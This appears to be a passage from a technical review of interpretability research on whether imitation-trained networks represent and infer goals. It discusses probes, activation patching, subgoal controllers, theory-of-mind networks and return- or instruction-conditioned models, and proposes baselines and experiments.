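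Random guessing would get all five moves right about 0.1% of the time, but that baseline is too low because routes to a goal often continue in a straight line. If each move repeated the previous one with probability 0.6, guessing one direction at random and repeating it would succeed 0.25 × 0.6⁴ ≈ 3.2% of the time. The decoded moves are therefore only modest evidence of a plan, and they don't show that the model worked backwards from the goal.

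Accuracy in decoding the map also fell after the reasoning, from about 75% to 60%, and the probe found the goal less reliably. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model shifts from representing the grid to representing its next action. If so, a probe placed just before the action could miss a goal that the model had already used to choose that action.

Other experiments added a key to the grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Without a door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs.

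Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. Imitation could produce this habit, which would compete with the goal in the prompt. The prompt's wording is another possible explanation, because it describes how keys and doors work and stresses that the agent must pick up the key before opening a door. Repeating the experiment without those instructions, or with an unfamiliar object in place of the key, would help distinguish between these explanations.

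### Patching in a different target

Arghal and colleagues also tested the effect of patching activations, which the maze studies did not do. They made pairs of 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and had no optimal move in common. They then copied activations from one run into the other, at the tokens for the whole grid, at only the changed cells, or just before or after the reasoning. Patching a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, but patching all layers at once always did. In a control where both grids had the same optimal move, the chosen move stayed the same in all 144 runs.

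They conclude that the information behind the choice is spread across layers. This fits the failure of single-layer patches, since later tokens may already have received information about the original goal in earlier layers, or may still be able to get it from elsewhere. The all-layer patches succeed, but neither isolates a representation of the goal that the model uses to choose its move. Replacing every layer's activations at the grid tokens is much like giving the model the other grid, and it was already clear that the model responds to the grid in its prompt. Replacing every layer's activations just before the answer comes close to copying the answer itself.

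### Where the target is and what it is for

The probes on GPT-OSS-20B locate both walls and the goal, so finding a target's position in a network's activations doesn't show that the network represents it as a goal. To represent the target as a goal, the network must use its position to choose among the available steps, including steps that lead away from it to get around a wall. Brinkmann and colleagues' network does this on short paths by working back from the goal to the step that leads there. The maze models that jump to the target from a dead end instead use its position to fill in the last cell.

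Prompts with two marked cells would distinguish more clearly between representing a cell as the goal and representing only its location. Researchers could train a network on mazes with loops in which one marked cell is the target and the other is a cell to avoid, then swap the two labels without moving either cell. The output of a probe for the marked cells' locations would stay the same, but a network that uses the target as its goal should produce a different route. Patching the activations that encode the labels, without changing the prompt, should then change the route in the same way, starting at forks well before either cell.

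## Goals the model has to infer from behaviour

In December 2025, Kobayashi and colleagues at Google published the most direct evidence that a network can infer its demonstrator's goal from behaviour. They studied agents that pursue a series of unstated subgoals.

### Agents that visit colours in order

In the simpler of the two environments, an agent walks around a 7×7 grid with eight coloured cells and four wall cells, in a new random layout each time. Its task is to step on certain colours in a certain order, and stepping on any other colour ends the episode. The colours always come in the same four pairs (0–1, 2–3, 4–5 and 6–7), and each pair is one subgoal. Each of the 16 training tasks consists of three subgoals, such as 0–1, then 4–5, then 2–3. The demonstrators take shortest paths. At each step the network receives the layout and the agent's position, but no reward and no description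 of the task. It can only tell from the earlier steps which colours the agent has already visited.

In the other environment, which is continuous, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant has to make three visits to coloured areas in order. Its actions are the torques on its eight joints, and each colour is its own subgoal. The grid-world network is a transformer, but the ant network is a recurrent model called Hawk, so only the grid-world results bear directly on transformers.

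Both networks minimise

L = Σₜ [ −ln p(aₜ | o₁…oₜ) − λ ln p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁…oₜ) ]

where a stands for actions and o for observations. The first term is the ordinary next-action loss. The second rewards predicting the next observation, with a weight λ of at most 0.01 in the grid world and 10 for the ant. To predict where the agent will be next, a network needs much the same inference as to predict its action, so this term also encourages it to infer the subgoal.

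The second term may matter more than its small weight in the grid world suggests. When Kobayashi and colleagues made it very small, some networks developed no subgoal representations that the researchers could use for steering. They suspect that a quirk of this environment caused the failure. Still, the positive results may not hold for networks that learn from actions alone.

### What the probe decodes

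Kobayashi and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer of a frozen six-layer grid-world network to identify which of four subgoals the agent was pursuing. Accuracy was about 30% in the early layers, compared with 25% for guessing, and jumped to about 50% around the middle layers. Within an episode, the probes assigned more probability to the correct subgoal as the agent took more steps. In networks trained for more than 100,000 steps, accuracy fell near the output, perhaps because the last layer keeps mainly the information needed to choose the next action.

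Perfect accuracy can't be expected, because different subgoals can begin with the same steps. But 50% is hard to interpret without a baseline, and the study reports none that uses the agent's history. The closest thing to a baseline is the probe placed before the first layer, where the activations contain only the current observation. It is a weak baseline because whether an agent is close to a colour depends on the combination of two positions, which a weighted sum of separate positions can't express.

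The structure of the tasks allows a rough calculation of a better baseline. Take a rule that uses only the colours the agent has stepped on so far. At the start, any of the four subgoals is possible, so the rule is right 25% of the time. Once the agent steps on colour 4, the subgoal must be 4–5, and the rule is right until the agent reaches colour 5. Two candidates then remain, because in the training tasks only two of the other subgoals ever follow a given one. If all 16 tasks are equally common and each of the six legs takes equally long, the rule's average accuracy is

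(0.25 + 1 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 1) / 6 ≈ 0.71

The probe's accuracy is well below this. A rule that also used the agent's movements would do even better, since any step that isn't on a shortest path to a colour rules out that colour as the next destination. The probe's accuracy is therefore not evidence that the network infers subgoals from the agent's movements. It could come from a partial memory of visited colours, which would also explain why the probe improves during an episode. The network may well hold more information than a linear probe can find. A fairer test would score the probe only on steps before the agent reaches the first colour of a pair, where using the visited colours alone gives an accuracy of 25% or 50%.

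Comparisons with history baselines have undermined a similar result. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) trained 15 transformers on sequences with hidden states, and their average loss came within about 0.02 of the best possible. Linear probes recovered the ideal beliefs about those states with an R² of 0.925 in the easiest setting and 0.777 in the hardest. But the probes did not reliably do better on trained networks than on untrained ones, and a baseline that received only the last four tokens matched or beat them.

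### One controller per subgoal

The interventions by Kobayashi and colleagues are stronger evidence than their probe. For each subgoal g, they trained a matrix U⁽ᵍ⁾, called a controller, that changes the residual stream e at one layer:

e ← e + U⁽ᵍ⁾e

They froze the network and inserted the controllers between two of its layers. They then ran it on recorded behaviour, activated the controller that matched the subgoal label at each step, and trained only the controllers to make the recorded actions more probable. Finally, they let the network act in the environment and switched on the controllers in the order a new task required.

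The grid-world test task was 0–1, 2–3, 4–5, 6–7, 0–1, 2–3. It had twice as many subgoals as any training task, and none of its transitions occurred in training. For example, the demonstrators never went from 0–1 to 2–3, only to 4–5 or 6–7. The ant's test task also contained only new transitions. The networks completed these tasks at a high rate with controllers near the middle layer. Without controllers, sampling actions had about a one-in-a-million chance of producing a successful episode.

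The controlled network can therefore pursue a chosen subgoal in a new layout, even when its training data would predict a different one. The controller for 2–3 stays the same while the agent walks to colour 2 and then to colour 3, so the network itself must track which colour comes next. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the layers after the controller translate the subgoal into individual moves, which would explain why controllers near the output work less well.

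However, the goal may have come from the controllers rather than the network. If the middle layers compute which direction leads to each colour, a controller for 2–3 could pick out the direction to colour 2 and write it straight into the part of the residual stream that determines the next action. The grid-world controllers have enough capacity for this, with 8,192 adjustable numbers each, compared with 256 for a steering vector in the same network.

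Some of the ant's success may also come from better execution, because the researchers trained its controllers on behaviour with less random noise than the behaviour the network originally learned from. In the grid world, the demonstrators were optimal in both datasets.

There is no evidence that the controllers work through the information the probe decodes. Kobayashi and colleagues did not steer with the probe's own directions, and decoding worked from the middle layers almost to the output, while steering worked best in the middle. One useful experiment would be to add the probe's direction for a subgoal and see whether the agent changes course. Another would be to train a controller for something no demonstrator wanted, such as reaching the nearest corner. If that controller worked just as well, the others' success would be little evidence of which goals the network had learned to represent.

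### Controllers found without labels

The next experiment removes the subgoal labels. A second network, the metacontroller, reads the frozen network's activations and generates the controllers itself. At each step, its encoder proposes a code z̃ of eight numbers. A switch β, between 0 and 1, then determines how far this proposal replaces the current code:

zₜ = βₜ·z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ)·zₜ₋₁

A β near 0 keeps the old code, and a β near 1 replaces it with the new one. A decoder turns the code into a matrix Uₜ, which changes the residual stream as before. The switch uses only the past, but during training the encoder receives the whole episode, because an agent's first steps often don't reveal its destination.

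Training minimises the next-action loss plus a penalty on how much information the codes carry. Neither term rewards rare switching or refers to subgoals, but the switch still became almost all-or-nothing and fired when the agent moved on to a new subgoal. In the grid world, it fired once per pair of colours. A second switch within the pair would be unnecessary because colour 5 always follows colour 4, which the network could have learned before it was frozen.

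This structure disappeared when the researchers trained the metacontroller and the base network together. For most penalty settings, the switch fired once, at the start of the episode. In the grid world, both networks started from random weights. In the ant environment, the base network started from its pretrained weights and the structure still disappeared, so pretraining was not enough without also freezing the base network.

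One likely reason is that a code for the whole task takes fewer bits. Identifying one of 16 tasks takes 4 bits, while identifying three subgoals separately, each out of four, takes 6, because the penalty treats every new code as independent of the earlier ones. A base network that is still learning can adapt to a code that means "task 7", but a frozen one has never had to respond to such a code. If this is right, the pretrained network's later layers respond more readily to the current subgoal than to a label for the whole task. The evidence is limited because the researchers judged by eye whether the switches matched the subgoals and used one base network per environment for this comparison.

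The timing of the switches is also ambiguous. In successful episodes, the subgoal always changes at a visible event, the agent's arrival at a coloured cell. A switch that detects arrivals would therefore look much like one that detects changes of intention, although in the grid world the arrival detector would have to ignore the first colour of each pair.

One way to test what the codes mean is to insert them in the middle of other episodes. Kobayashi and colleagues did this in the ant environment, using codes that had been active when the ant reached a given colour. Inserting a "go to blue" code raised the rate of reaching blue from 23% to 36%. The transition from colour 0 to colour 1 never appeared in training, and inserting the code for colour 1 raised its success rate from 10% to 24%. Both effects are much weaker than one would expect if each code simply set the ant's destination, though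 Kobayashi and colleagues note that they obtained the codes by noisy sampling.

The codes were nevertheless useful for reinforcement learning. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a system to choose codes instead of individual actions, with a single reward for completing the whole test task, and it reached a high success rate. Neither reinforcement learning on individual actions nor the same code-based method with the jointly trained networks succeeded within a million episodes.

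### A goal, a place or a routine

The subgoals clearly pass the first of the four tests for a represented goal, because agents on the same grid can head for different colours. The second test, decoding beyond a simple baseline, is unresolved. The controllers pass the third by redirecting behaviour, though they may supply part of the goal. On the fourth, steering works on new layouts and new orders, but the study doesn't report whether decoding does.

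Even if a network passes these tests, what it represents can be described in several ways. In reinforcement learning, an option is a reusable routine with a rule for when to stop. Kobayashi and colleagues use "abstract action" and "subgoal" interchangeably, but the two differ. For the pair 4–5, the training data are the same whether an agent wants to reach colour 5 and has to visit colour 4 first, or just has the habit of visiting 4 and then 5.

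The colours and walls change position in every episode, so the routine can't be a fixed list of moves, and in that respect the representation resembles a goal. But each subgoal is also a visible place, and in the grid world the demonstrators always reach it by a shortest path. The network could therefore encode "heading for blue by the shortest path" as a single label, with no separate part for the outcome. The most defensible reading is that the network represents a label for an option, which is defined largely by where it ends.

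Researchers could sharpen the distinction with two changes to the environment. They could move the blue cell after steering the network towards it. A network that represents blue as the goal should change course, while one that represents a location should continue to the old spot. They could also train on two kinds of demonstrator, one that takes shortest paths and one that keeps close to walls. If the network represents the goal separately, copying that representation from one kind to the other should change the destination but not the style of walking.

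Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, ran a version of this second test on a language model that writes code. The prompt lists two to four subtasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome, so the model doesn't have to infer them. The researchers found 122 attention heads whose output carries the next subtask. When they copied this output into the model's run on a program in a different programming language, the model wrote code for the same subtask in up to 96% of cases, with the syntax of the new language. The heads therefore carry the subtask separately from the syntax, a separation missing from the colour tasks.

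The subtask can also be decoded early from the same heads. Sen Sharma and colleagues inserted the heads' output into a separate run that prompted the model to describe the operation. Output taken at the end of the previous line gave a description that matched the upcoming code about 60% of the time, and output taken three tokens before the code began gave a match at least 90% of the time. A second language model judged the matches and gave credit for partial ones. Blocking the 122 heads from attending to the task and the code hardly reduced performance, but blocking a wider set of 250 reduced it sharply, so other heads can perform the same function.

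Sen Sharma and colleagues argue that the model frequently rereads the task in the prompt, compares it with the code written so far, and works on what remains, rather than carrying its goal forward from token to token. A network predicting an agent with an unstated goal has no task description to reread. It may have to infer the goal again from the history at each step, in which case a probe could succeed at one step and fail at the next even though the agent's goal hasn't changed.

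### Networks built to infer goals

Some researchers design networks specifically to infer what an agent wants, a task they call machine theory of mind. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues built an early one, ToMnet (*Machine Theory of Mind*, 2018). Doering, Malladi and colleagues built a recent one with separate outputs for desires and beliefs (*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, 2026). These networks differ from the ones above mainly in what they are given during training.

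| Network | What it learns to predict | Goal labels in training |
|---|---|---|
| Kobayashi and colleagues, base network | Next action and next observation | None |
| Kobayashi and colleagues, labelled controllers | Next action | Current subgoal, given as an input |
| Kobayashi and colleagues, metacontroller | Next action | None, but the encoder reads the whole episode |
| Rabinowitz and colleagues | Next action, object taken and future positions | None, but the object taken is usually the goal |
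| Doering and colleagues | Destination, preferences and beliefs | Labels for all three |

One part of ToMnet compresses an agent's past episodes into a short vector meant to capture the agent's lasting traits. Another part uses this vector to predict what the same agent will do in a new grid. In the experiment on goals, each agent strongly preferred one of four objects. When the vector had only two numbers, the vectors of agents with different favourites formed visibly separate groups. This also happened when Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the network to predict only next actions, without labels for which object the agent eventually took.

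That is a cleaner case of goal inference than the colour probe in one respect, because the past episodes had different layouts from the new one and remembering a location wouldn't help. But the evidence is a plot of the vectors, with no probe accuracy, and the two-number limit forces the network to compress information. In a later experiment with more varied agents, ToMnet needed a vector of eight numbers, and the researchers found it hard to see any structure in it. Preferences became visible only after they added a penalty on the information in the vector.

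ToMnet also uses these vectors. In the later experiment, its loss for predicting which object a new agent would take was 0.14. Giving it another agent's vector raised the loss to 0.78. A version given neither past episodes nor the earlier steps of the current episode had a loss of 0.36, so the wrong vector evidently misleads the network. However, the vector also encodes the kind of agent, for example whether the agent can see the maze, and the loss doesn't show whether predictions moved towards the other agent's favourite object.

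Rabinowitz and colleagues also found that ToMnet's predictions depended on whether an agent had gone out of its way for an object, not just on which object it had taken. In one experiment, a fifth of the agents were penalised heavily for moving and so usually took the nearest object. If an agent had gone out of its way for an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek orange again from anywhere in a new grid. But if an agent had taken a green object that was the nearest one, ToMnet predicted that it would generally take whatever was nearby.

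In another experiment, objects sometimes swapped places outside an agent's view. ToMnet predicted that the agent would still return to where it had last seen its favourite object, and it made similar predictions even when its training data contained no swaps. The experiment separates an object's actual location from the agent's expected destination, which the colour tasks never do. But the predictions don't require an explicit representation of the agent's belief, since ToMnet could have learned a simpler rule that distant changes rarely affect an agent's next step.

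Doering and colleagues give their network much more help. Their simulated pedestrians walk to one of 24 places, grouped into six categories such as food and classes. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and may wrongly believe that some places are closed. Three transformer encoders read the pedestrian's past routes, recent routes and current route so far. The network then has to estimate the pedestrian's preferences and beliefs, and it predicts the destination from only these two estimates and an encoding of the current route. The simulator provides the true answers as labels during training but not at test time.

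Halfway along a route, the network predicted the right destination 36.3% of the time, compared with 12.3% for ranking places by how often the pedestrian had visited them. A Bayesian method given the rule the pedestrians use to choose their steps scored 34.8%. But with the full route, the Bayesian method reached 93.1% and the network only 55.6%.

Replacing the network's estimates of pedestrians' preferences changed the predicted destination as expected. When Doering and colleagues substituted a uniform preference over the places in another category, the predicted probability of that category rose by an average of 34 percentage points. With more realistic preferences, averaged from the network's own estimates, it rose by about 15. Marking the destination as closed in the estimated beliefs made it less likely. But the belief estimates were poor. Their F1 score for detecting places that pedestrians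 wrongly thought were closed was 33%, and a version of the network without belief estimates predicted destinations about equally well.

The successful edits are useful for exploring what a pedestrian would do with different desires, but they are weak evidence about ordinary imitation-trained models. Doering and colleagues trained one set of numbers to equal the preferences and gave the destination output no other access to past routes, so changing those numbers could be expected to have an effect. They also say they do not claim to identify mental states without labels. By contrast, the base network of Kobayashi and colleagues has no component reserved for the subgoal, so finding a representation of it there would be evidence that prediction alone can produce one.

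### Returns and instructions

Other models of recorded behaviour receive a target as an input. *Decision Transformer* (2021) introduced a well-known design in which each step of the sequence includes the return-to-go, the sum of all rewards from that step to the end:

Rₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_H

where H is the last step. During training this number comes from the recorded episode, and afterwards a user can set it to the return they want. Across all the tasks tested, the returns the model obtained correlated strongly with the returns requested. In the Atari game Pong and two simulated walking tasks they matched almost perfectly. In another game, Seaquest, researchers could request a return higher than any in the training data, and the model sometimes managed to extrapolate.

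*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes an ideal return-conditioned model as a family of policies, one for each target return. These policies usually share a reward function, so the target determines how fully the model should achieve the same goal. The target is therefore closer to a skill setting than to a goal, like the player ratings that Maia-2 takes as input. To test whether a model infers the return from behaviour, researchers could train one on the same episodes with the returns removed, then probe it for the return that each agent went on to obtain.

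Robot-control transformers usually receive the goal as an instruction. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) probes two such models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, after changing only the requested object, for example from ketchup to milk. The probe's label is the newly requested object, and each scene has six possible targets, so a probe can't succeed just by recognising the scene. A second probe identifies the scene. As the title indicates, these models can encode the target without that information controlling what the robot does.

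*Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) links decoding to success more closely. It trains probes to locate the instructed object in the robot's camera image, using 515 instructions in 256 simulated scenes. Robots tended to succeed more often on instructions where the probe was more accurate. The paper acknowledges that this correlation doesn't establish a cause. For instance, a small or partly hidden target could make both decoding and grasping harder.

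Both robot studies test whether a model can find and use a target that someone has named. Removing the instructions from the training data would make the same set-up a test of whether a model can infer the target. The model would have to predict the arm's next movement from its earlier ones, and researchers could test whether a probe identifies the target before the arm has clearly turned towards it. A classifier given only the arm's path and the objects' positions would provide the history baseline that the colour experiment lacks.
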